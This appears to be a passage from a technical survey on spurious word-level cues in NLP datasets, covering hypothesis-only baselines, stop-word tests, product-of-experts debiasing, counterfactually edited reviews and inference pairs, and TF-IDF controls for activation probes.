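The z-statistic also grows with the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a person drawing examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. The word then has the favoured label in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases, however much data the person collects, but z is about √n × r/(2 − r) after n occurrences of the word. With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6% and z reaches 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. With r = 0.5, the share is 66.7% and z reaches 5 after 225.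 Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes more words significant, and Gardner and colleagues found many fewer such words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

Contextual encoders pick up some of these weak associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 words with the lowest. The average probability ALBERT gave the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, fine-tuned on an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. However, Serrano and colleagues also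 found strong evidence of word bias in most of the models they tested on complete examples.

### Should any single word predict a label?

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single feature of the input. They argue that tasks meant to test language understanding should have this property. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic remark or after a negation, so wouldn't decide from that word alone whether a review is positive. On this view, every association between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise. They accept that the association is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as a sign that the system understands how people express opinions.

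Jacob Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a topic ("the pizza"), a linking phrase that may contain a negation ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious"). The sentiment depends only on the last two. Words can become associated with the label in three ways:

- Reviewers happen to like pizza more than sushi.
- Negations are more common in one class than in the other.
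- Negation doesn't reverse the adjective in exactly half of the cases.

Some word will predict the label unless the topics are balanced and half of the sentences in each class contain a negation. Eisenstein concludes that this balance, which produces the XOR pattern, almost never occurs in more realistic grammars.

Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, where neither "delicious" nor "disappointing" predicts the label on its own, replacing one with the other would still flip the correct label because the words keep their meanings. The z-statistic also can't distinguish "amazing" from "pizza" if both occur mostly in positive reviews. Eisenstein expects the association for "amazing" to last better, because word frequencies change between sources more easily than word meanings do. Reviewers from another source might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. A high z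 is therefore a reason to examine a word, but deciding whether the cue is spurious requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues define a cue's probability of necessity as the chance that replacing the cue changes the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the cue into an example with another label produces the label in question. "Spielberg" scores low on both for positive reviews, while "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient. "The movie is brilliant" is fairly sufficient, since adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive.

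The word "nobody", like "not", can be necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient for one. If a caption describes a sleeping man, "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts it, and replacing "nobody" with "somebody" removes the contradiction. But "Nobody is on the beach" follows from a caption about an empty beach. SNLI contains very few pairs like the second, so a model can do well on it by predicting contradiction whenever "nobody" appears.

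The distinction affects what developers can safely remove. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then repeatedly erased from its vectors the information a linear classifier could use to detect a given cue. Erasing "!!", which they had added to the end of some hypotheses, had little effect on accuracy. But accuracy fell sharply on pairs with high word overlap and no entailment when they erased the overlap between premise and hypothesis, a cue that is often necessary. They suggest that for cues like overlap, a model needs more examples of the rare combinations or more capacity to learn them.

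### Classifiers that see only one of two sentences

A partial-input test can show how well many weak cues predict the label together, which a single-word statistic can't. In natural language inference, this usually means deleting every premise and training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The question makes little sense without the premise, so accuracy should stay near that of always choosing the most common label.

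Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, using single words and pairs of adjacent words as features. The classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with baselines of about 35%.

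Gururangan and colleagues trace the cues to the crowd workers' habits. To write something that had to be true, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") or an exact number with "at least". They added a purpose or a reason to neutral sentences, and for contradictions they used negations or described people sleeping. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers included "animals outdoors" and a puppy that runs "to catch a stick".

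Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained an LSTM with fixed word vectors on ten datasets, using only the hypothesis from each example. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
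| MultiNLI (development data) | Written by crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Converted from exam questions | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Generated by a program | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Paraphrased by a program | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the model never did better than always predicting the majority label. The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, although on SPR the model beat the best published result from systems given both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues point out that background knowledge may explain part of a high score from the hypothesis alone, because some statements are unlikely to be true whatever the premise.

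On SNLI, more powerful models are only slightly better at predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. FastText got 67.0%, the LSTM 69.0%, and a BERT model trained by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* 70.1%. Counting words and word pairs thus achieves about nine tenths of BERT's improvement over always predicting the most common label. Most of the information about the label is in the hypotheses' vocabulary, which is as accessible to a contextual encoder as to a word-presence model.

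The problem also occurs in clinical text and in hypotheses written by a language model. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports an F1 score of 62.6 for fastText on hypotheses from a clinical dataset, compared with 33.3 for always predicting the same label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), models trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses did better on hypotheses written by GPT-4 than on SNLI's own. A naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one probability per word, scored 64% on SNLI and 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses, while BERT scored 72% and 88%. GPT-4 seems to produce the same cues as the crowd workers, but more regularly.

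Changing how people write the examples can reduce the problem. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), writers tried to produce hypotheses that a current model would get wrong. RoBERTa trained on this data scored only 42.6% in the second round and 41.5% in the third when given the hypothesis alone. It did only slightly better with both sentences, scoring 43.3% and 43.0%. The collection method made the cues less useful, but RoBERTa still didn't learn the task.

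### Stop words and shuffled words

A developer can check a review dataset for shortcuts by deleting the words that should show whether a review is positive or negative. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, kept only stop words, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled them. They fine-tuned and tested BERT on these shuffled words. They also tried a simple classifier that compares how often each stop word occurs in positive and negative training texts. Guessing would be right half the time on each dataset.

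| Dataset | Stop-word counts | BERT, shuffled stop words | BERT, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 64.3% | 68.7% | 94.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 60.4% | 60.5% | 85.2% |
| SST film reviews | 62.4% | 60.3% | 92.4% |
| Yelp business reviews | 70.4% | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| Twitter emotions | 58.2% | 57.8% | 98.4% |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | 57.5% | 63.1% | 66.9% |

BERT did no better than the counts on three of the six datasets. On the other three it did better, but it may have used the number of stop words or combinations of them. The BoolQ result is the most worrying, since BERT scored less than four points higher with the complete question and passage than with a jumble of stop words.

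Liusie and colleagues treat everything that remains after this deletion as spurious. That goes a little too far, because their stop-word list, from the NLTK software library, includes "no", "not" and "too". These words are genuine cues in many reviews by the all-else-equal test, and some of the accuracy probably comes from them.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Liusie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then tested it on shuffled stop words. BERT was right 57.7% of the time, and a network of the same design without pretraining was right 60.0% of the time. On the Twitter data, where IMDB's stop-word patterns no longer hold, the predictions of the network without pretraining still followed those patterns, while BERT's followed them only mildly. This agrees with Chiang's argument that pretraining makes a network less dependent on spurious cues, although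 it doesn't test the mechanism Chiang proposed.

Shuffling the words of a text is another test, and it doesn't require deleting anything. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding flaws in inference data and models, lists it among the partial-input methods. Shuffling can't change the prediction of a word-presence model. If it rarely changes the prediction of a contextual encoder, the encoder makes little use of word order on those texts.

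A network can handle the negations in the worked example without using word order, so we can't conclude that the encoder adds up one contribution per word. Pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are a stricter test because a model that ignores order must get one wrong.

An encoder trained on normal text may do badly on shuffled text merely because such text is unfamiliar. Shuffling the training text too, as Liusie and colleagues did with their stop words, avoids this problem and measures how much of the label can be predicted without word order.

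### Cues that exist and cues that models use

If a model succeeds when given only part of each input, the dataset contains cues in that part. A model trained on complete examples might still ignore them, as BERT and RoBERTa ignored the pairing of "always" with "never" in Ravuru and Srivastava's study. To find out, researchers have to change the input and see whether the prediction changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applies this approach to inference models that may neglect the premise.

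Xu and Gao (2026) report in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that some models used a cue that others, given the same data, did not. The task was to identify the step where an AI agent's run went wrong, using the log of the run. The benchmark's builders had caused each failure by inserting an error at a known step. A logistic regression on TF-IDF features found the faulty step in each of 311 runs of one agent, although it scored each step in isolation. GPT-4.1 read the whole log and found the faulty step in 58.8% of those runs.

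A second cue in these logs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 points of accuracy. Four language models that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on its labels had scored at least 99.7%, and they lost between 31 and 99 points. The logistic regression has no information about where the reasoning stops, and it lost 9 points, so the added text by itself explains only a small part of the larger losses. Fine-tuning on labels is also the normal way to build a classifier from BERT.

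A partial-input model that fails proves even less. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the two together determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
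| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so its z-statistic is zero. The code word doesn't help a classifier that is given only one sentence, but a model given both sentences can use the two code words to get every label right without understanding either sentence.

When Feng and colleagues also gave their hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". People in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, and similar training pairs were contradictions, so the model could use "camera" to predict the label even though a person would learn nothing from it.

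### Training a model on what a shallow one misses

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the examples a shallow classifier gets right, an obvious way to remove a dataset's cues, can create new ones. If all contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would occur mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and would then predict those labels.

A method called product of experts keeps all the examples. Developers first train a biased model, for example on hypotheses alone, and freeze it. They then train the main model by adding the two models' log-probabilities and computing the loss from the combined prediction:

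loss = −log softmax(log p_biased + log p_main), evaluated at the correct label

Suppose there are two labels and the main model still gives each a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined prediction is also 0.9, and the loss gradient on the main model's score for that label has size 0.1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. If the biased model gives the correct label only 0.1, the gradient has size 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue misleads. Developers discard the biased model after training.

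In the worked example with the 80% name cue, a biased model given only names would contribute a log-odds of 1.39 for "Spielberg". The main model would then do best by giving "good" its usual 2.20 and the name zero.

This works for the cues that the biased model captures. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested six datasets built for the study, each with a real task, a targeted cue and a hidden cue that the biased model didn't capture. In one, BERT had to decide whether two sentences differed by a synonym or by an antonym. The targeted cue was the word "like" or "love" in a fixed phrase, and the hidden cue was whether both sentences began with the same few words. Ravichander and colleagues measured how often BERT's predictions agreed with each cue, where 50% means no influence. The table gives the results for four of the datasets, before and after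 product of experts.

| Task | Agreement with targeted cue | Agreement with hidden cue | Accuracy without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 98.6% → 50.2% | 53.4% → 60.3% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Synonym or antonym | 90.2% → 49.5% | 75.0% → 100% | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| "And" and "or" logic | 84.7% → 49.5% | 63.7% → 74.6% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Common-sense pronouns | 92.4% → 47.7% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 50.6% |

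The targeted cue lost its influence in every case, and the hidden cue gained some. BERT shifted only slightly toward the hidden cue on tasks it could do, but completely on the pronoun task, which it never learned. Ravichander and colleagues also removed the hidden cue from the data, and BERT stayed near chance on the pronouns. A developer who checked only the targeted cue would have counted all four cases as successes. The datasets are artificial, with at most two cues each, so the size of the effect in ordinary data is uncertain.

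Reweighting training examples can similarly shift a bias from single words to word pairs. Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI so that thousands of single words became less predictive. The average gap between a word's label shares and an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but the gap for a random sample of adjacent word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

Product of experts doesn't necessarily erase a cue from a model's vectors. Joshi and colleagues found that after debiasing, the extractability of word overlap in RoBERTa rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.2 on their scale, while the extractability of the irrelevant "!!" fell from 47.6 to 42.9. A model that learns to combine overlap with other information still has to represent overlap, so finding it in the vectors isn't a sign that debiasing failed.

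### Word counts as a control

Shallow models can also serve as a control for claims about large ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple classifiers with no access to the model could reliably tell which test texts were in the training data and which weren't. The two groups of texts differed, so a successful attack on them is no evidence that the attacker extracted anything from the model.

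Similar doubts apply to probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations (internal vectors) of large language models. A probe that detects unsafe prompts may be using information already available from the prompts' vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore fits a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as its probes, to TF-IDF features of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only if it outperforms both a TF-IDF classifier and always predicting the most common label.

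By that standard, some probes do well. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tested probes for ten emotions, *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a request calls for, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested probes for several concepts, including sentiment. AUROC, in the last row, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

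| What the classifier predicts | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, accuracy | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Required capabilities, accuracy | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| Required capabilities with misleading wording, accuracy | 38.6% | 60.5% |
| Sentiment, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.97 |

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* attributes the gap for sentiment to sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad", which an additive model should struggle with. The emotion study has a more direct check, a probe on the network's initial vectors, which don't yet contain any context. The probe scored 54.5%, almost exactly the same as word counts, and the nine-point gain appeared only in later layers.

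For other concepts, classifiers that see only the words do nearly as well as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tried to detect responses that tell users what they want to hear. TF-IDF classifiers reached 0.84 to 0.97 AUROC, 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes.

The apparent gap between word statistics and probes also depends on the data. A TF-IDF classifier must learn every word's weight from labelled texts, and in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* its AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. Test texts from a new source can widen the gap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained its classifiers on synthetic conversations, and word statistics did clearly worse than the probe on the separate evaluation sets. In *Structured but Silent*, misleading wording doubled the probe's lead, but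 the probe lost 33.5 points, so it may have relied partly on surface cues too.

Two models can get the same score while working differently. On another benchmark of failed agent runs, Xu and Gao found that a TF-IDF classifier and GPT-4.1 each identified 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. The word-based classifier was better on errors that the benchmark's builders had inserted (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 was far better on mistakes that agents had made on their own (54.5% against 20.0%). Either could have scored higher with a different mix of the two kinds.

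## Tests on texts edited to change the correct label

Researchers can test whether a model uses the words that determine a text's label by editing only those words so that the correct label changes. A model that keeps its old prediction either relied on the rest of the text or didn't understand the new words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used this idea to compare word-presence models with BERT in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, and many later studies have reused or criticised their data.

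### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers 65 cents per text to turn positive IMDB reviews negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Many swapped adjectives. Others raised a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around words such as "deep" to suggest sarcasm. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions, which left 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

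They then trained five models on only the original reviews and tested them on both the original and revised reviews. The SVM and naive Bayes models used TF-IDF word features. The Bi-LSTM, an LSTM that processes the text in both directions, started from random word vectors. ELMo, a pretrained network that predates BERT, also gives each word a vector that depends on its context. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original reviews, then on the revised ones.

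| Model | Trained on 1,707 originals | Trained on 19,000 originals |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% → 51.0% | 87.8% → 60.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% → 47.3% | 84.3% → 42.8% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% → 55.7% | 86.3% → 68.0% |
| ELMo with an LSTM | 81.9% → 66.7% | 86.5% → 64.3% |
| BERT | 87.4% → 82.2% | 93.2% → 88.3% |

The SVM wasn't guessing on the revised reviews, although Kaushik and colleagues describe its 51.0% accuracy as the level of random guessing. It classified 80% of the original reviews correctly. If it had given both versions of every review the same label, it would have been right on a revised review only when it was wrong on the original, and would have scored 20% on the revised reviews. Given its two accuracies, it must have classified both versions correctly in 31% to 51% of pairs. The same calculation for BERT gives 70% to 82%.

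An additive model can fail this test even when it has sensible weights for the sentiment words. Suppose the replaced words contribute E to the score of a positive review, the new words contribute E′, and the unedited words contribute U. The model gets both versions right only if

E + U > 0 and E′ + U < 0

A long review has many unedited words, so U can easily be too large for the edit to change the prediction. In the worked example, two independent 80% cues had a combined weight of 2.77 and "good" had a weight of 2.20. If both cues are negative, changing "bad" to "good" raises the score from −4.97 to −0.57, and the prediction stays negative.

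Training on eleven times as much data helped the SVM but hardly narrowed the gap between its scores on the original and revised reviews. Naive Bayes improved by 9.4 points on the originals but got worse on the revised reviews, so a developer with only an ordinary test set would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

### Training without the edited words

The drop on revised reviews can reflect both a model's reliance on irrelevant text and its failure to learn the words that the editors wrote. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton therefore deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and left the test reviews whole. The remaining text of each training review is compatible with either verdict. A model that still learns to predict the label must be using text that doesn't determine it, so this test gives the most direct evidence of what the models learn from irrelevant text.

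The SVM reached 57.8%, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, against 50% for guessing. BERT scored 49.2% and ELMo 50.3%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that only the models without pretraining learned spurious cues from the remaining text.

A later experiment casts doubt on that interpretation. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced words in the 1,707 training reviews with random words instead of deleting them. They again tested first on original reviews and then on revised ones.

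| Words replaced in training | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% → 51.8% | 81.5% → 49.4% | 87.4% → 82.2% |
| All edited words | 76.7% → 17.1% | 63.8% → 29.7% | 69.0% → 31.8% |
| All other words | 78.0% → 74.3% | 71.7% → 66.1% | 71.3% → 81.0% |

With the edited words scrambled, BERT learned enough from the remaining words to classify 69.0% of original reviews correctly. It scored 31.8% on revised reviews, almost exactly the 31.0% it would have scored by giving each one the same label as its original. So BERT does learn spurious cues when it has no better cues to learn from. Its 49.2% in the deletion test may only mean that fine-tuning failed, since a network that has learned nothing also scores about 50%.

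The SVM's results are also hard to reconcile. Deleting words and replacing them with random ones should lower a word-presence model's accuracy by similar amounts, yet the SVM scored 57.8% in one experiment and 76.7% in the other. Its accuracy with nothing replaced also differed (80.0% and 87.8%), so the two experiments probably weren't set up quite the same way.

Text that a worker left unedited is also not always irrelevant to the label, since some of it was a genuine cue to another worker. When two workers revised the same review, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews.

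In the row with nothing replaced, where the models had both kinds of text, BERT's predictions mostly followed the edited words and the SVM's didn't. But replacing only 10% of the other words in training raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 82.2% to 92.8%, which suggests that irrelevant text had caused some of its errors too.

Kaushik and colleagues offer an explanation based on linear regression. Let a genuine feature determine the label, apart from noise, and let a spurious feature share a common cause with the genuine one. If the model observes the genuine feature exactly, the spurious feature gets a weight of zero. If it observes the genuine feature with measurement error of variance v, and every other variance and coefficient in the system is 1, their formulas reduce to

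genuine weight = 3/(3 + 2v), spurious weight = v/(3 + 2v)

As v rises from 1 to 6, the first weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Kaushik and colleagues argue that something similar happens in a network with imperfect features learned from limited data. On this account, pretraining would help because BERT can already interpret sentiment words fairly accurately, which leaves less to predict from the other words.

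### Sentence pairs

BERT's advantage largely disappears in natural language inference. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had workers revise SNLI pairs to fit each of the two other labels, changing only the premise in some revisions and only the hypothesis in others. Three workers then checked every label. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
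|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

The revised premises are the harder test because the label changes while the hypothesis, which is enough to predict many of SNLI's labels, stays the same. A model that ignored premises would get both revisions wrong for every pair it had classified correctly, and one of the two right for every other pair. With 90.4% accuracy on the original pairs, it would score 4.8% on the revised premises. An LSTM that saw only hypotheses came very close to this pattern, scoring 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the revised premises. BERT scored 54.3%, so it did use the premises, but it still got nearly half of the revised pairs wrong after training on 500,000 examples.

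BERT did so much better on reviews because the new words in an edited review usually indicate the new label by themselves. A worker who replaces "captivating" with "mind numbing" has written a negative phrase that was probably in BERT's pretraining data, while the SVM learned only from labelled reviews. In one of the inference examples, the hypothesis is that a man is outside, and the worker edited the premise to put him in front of a chair instead of a grill. This changed the label from entailment to neutral, but the effect of "chair" on the label depends on the hypothesis.

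The result on reviews may therefore be due as much to BERT's knowledge of individual words as to its use of context. It supports the claim that BERT relies less on shortcuts in sentiment classification than a word-presence model does, but it is poor evidence about tasks that depend on relations between sentences. The two tasks also differ in text length and number of labels, and Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton didn't measure how accurately people classify the revised texts, so the size of the contrast is hard to interpret.

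### Which difference between the models matters?

BERT differs from the SVM in many ways, including its access to word order, its size and its pretraining, and a comparison of five models can't isolate the effect of any one of these. The Bi-LSTM also has access to word order, yet with 1,707 training reviews it beat the SVM by only 4.7 points on revised text, which suggests that order alone contributed little. ELMo, which has both context and pretraining, scored between the Bi-LSTM and BERT with 1,707 reviews but below the Bi-LSTM with 19,000.

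A BERT-sized network without pretraining or a classifier on averaged word2vec vectors would have helped to separate these factors. The Bi-LSTM can't stand in for a word2vec model, because its random starting vectors contain no information from unlabelled text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton suggest that BERT benefited from seeing a larger body of text in which the spurious patterns may not have held. Chiang's theory of pretraining gives a different reason.

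The style of the edits may also affect the results. Kaushik and colleagues trained models to tell original reviews from revised ones, and BERT was right 77.3% of the time and naive Bayes 69.2%, so the revised reviews have a recognisable style. A model trained only on originals can't have learned to exploit that style, but unfamiliar phrasing might lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. When the models had to tell original from revised sentence pairs, none beat the most common answer by more than 3 points, so the poor results on revised premises are less likely to come from obvious traces of editing.

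### Edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit test examples to make contrast sets. A contrast set is a test example and one or more slightly changed versions of it, which usually have a different correct label. The researchers did not look at any model's predictions while editing, to avoid writing examples that targeted one model's weaknesses.

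For IMDB, the experts revised the same 488 test reviews as the crowd workers and used the same BERT setup. BERT's accuracy fell 9.6 points, from 93.8% to 84.2%, about twice the 4.9 points it lost on the crowd's revisions after training on 19,000 reviews. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on the revised versions, so the experts hadn't just made the reviews confusing.

BERT classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs, which is about the lowest figure possible given its accuracy on each version. In nearly all the other pairs, it must therefore have given both versions the same label, although the correct label had changed. This could result from reliance on the parts of the text that were not edited, or from a failure to detect how the edit changed the meaning.

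Results on the other datasets broadly fit the contrast between words and relations. RoBERTa lost only 4.6 points when judging whether a sentence supported or opposed a claim, but 15.0 on yes/no questions about a passage. A BERT-based system lost 25.7 on questions that require arithmetic or ordering events. Gardner and colleagues warn that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the edits differ. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal failures but can't prove that a model has none, since nobody can write every relevant variation of a text.

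### Training on the edits

Revised texts can also serve as training data. "Horror" was one of the most negative words for the linear models trained on the original reviews. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to remove it, so when the original and revised reviews are combined, every horror review has a copy with the same genre and the opposite label. The word then occurs equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

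After training on the 1,707 originals and their revisions, the SVM scored 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on revised ones. BERT scored 88.5% and 95.1%. The SVM still used only word features, so its earlier failure came largely from the training data rather than an inability to represent a better rule.

Part of the SVM's gain must come from learning the editors' vocabulary, since the revised test reviews share it. An SVM trained only on revised reviews classified 91.2% of revised reviews correctly but only 58.3% of originals. Tests on reviews from other sources are more convincing. Training on the combined data instead of the same number of unedited reviews raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 81.8% to 87.6% for the SVM and from 85.3% to 89.4% for BERT. ELMo's accuracy fell 0.7 points on Amazon reviews, the only decline among 15 comparisons.

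The benefit of training on revised examples mostly disappears for natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and revised pairs with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The combined set of original and revised pairs gave no advantage on MultiNLI. It did give better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more varied text. Because each revision repeats most of another example, the combined set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

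Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that balancing removes the association between the label and any word that editors leave unchanged, even if that word is a genuine cue. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza and a worker changes "eating" in the hypothesis to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so a naive Bayes model trained on this pair would give it no weight, although changing it to "three" would also have changed the label.

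Joshi and He worked out the cost for a linear model whose genuine features have a total strength of 1, of which the edits change a share s. The spurious features are equally strong in training and useless at test time. Augmentation then makes the model worse than no augmentation if

s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

So the editors would have to cover about three quarters of the genuine signal before their edits were certain not to backfire. They may come closer to this with film reviews than with sentence pairs, because they have to change most of the opinions in a review to keep it coherent, whereas changing one word can be enough to reverse an inference.

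In their experiments, RoBERTa showed the same effect when trained on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 revisions in which workers had only inserted words. On new pairs revised by insertion, it scored 79.3%, compared with 74.9% for RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. It did worse than the model trained on ordinary pairs when workers had swapped a word (67.8% vs. 75.2%) or had added or removed a negation (55.0% vs. 69.3%). Training on more varied edits improved accuracy on MultiNLI even when the number of examples stayed the same.

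Revisions can also strengthen a spurious association. Workers often wrote contradictions by inserting a negation, so contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with "no" or "not" in the revised data than in the original sample. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Training on revisions lowered its accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues also found worse results on hypotheses to which a program had added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true".

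Training on edited pairs may help less when a model has stronger pretraining. In Joshi and He's comparison on MultiNLI, BERT scored about the same with edited pairs (60.2%) as with ordinary ones (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with edited pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary ones (73.8%).

Some of these problems might come from requiring minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to write freer versions of review sentences, which kept the topic but could change the structure. RoBERTa trained with these versions did better on most outside sources than RoBERTa trained with crowd workers' edits. Training with the crowd workers' edits still gave better results on tests that people had also written by minimal editing. Howard and colleagues think this may be because the training and test texts were similar.

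### Edits by language models

Newer language models can write contrast sets at much lower cost than experts. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that IMDB contrast sets from such models lower accuracy about as much as human-written sets do. The quality of the edits matters more when they are used for training. *Macro* (2026) added a language model's edits to the training data of two topic classifiers. Edits that the model wrote directly lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a version of the model trained to write better edits raised accuracy on both tasks.

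Recent classifiers still often fail on edited texts. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) is about sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service, such as the food in a restaurant. A model trained on ordinary data had 87.2% accuracy on the standard test but scored only 62.8 on edited pairs. Adding validated edits to the training data raised the second score to 74.6, while adding word swaps from a sentiment dictionary raised it only to 64.1. This task lies between the other two, because a classifier needs to know both what "excellent" means and whether it refers to the food or the service.

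In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and larger models made more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence. Swapping sentiment words was often enough to change the prediction for film reviews, whereas inference usually required changes to entities, actions or relations.

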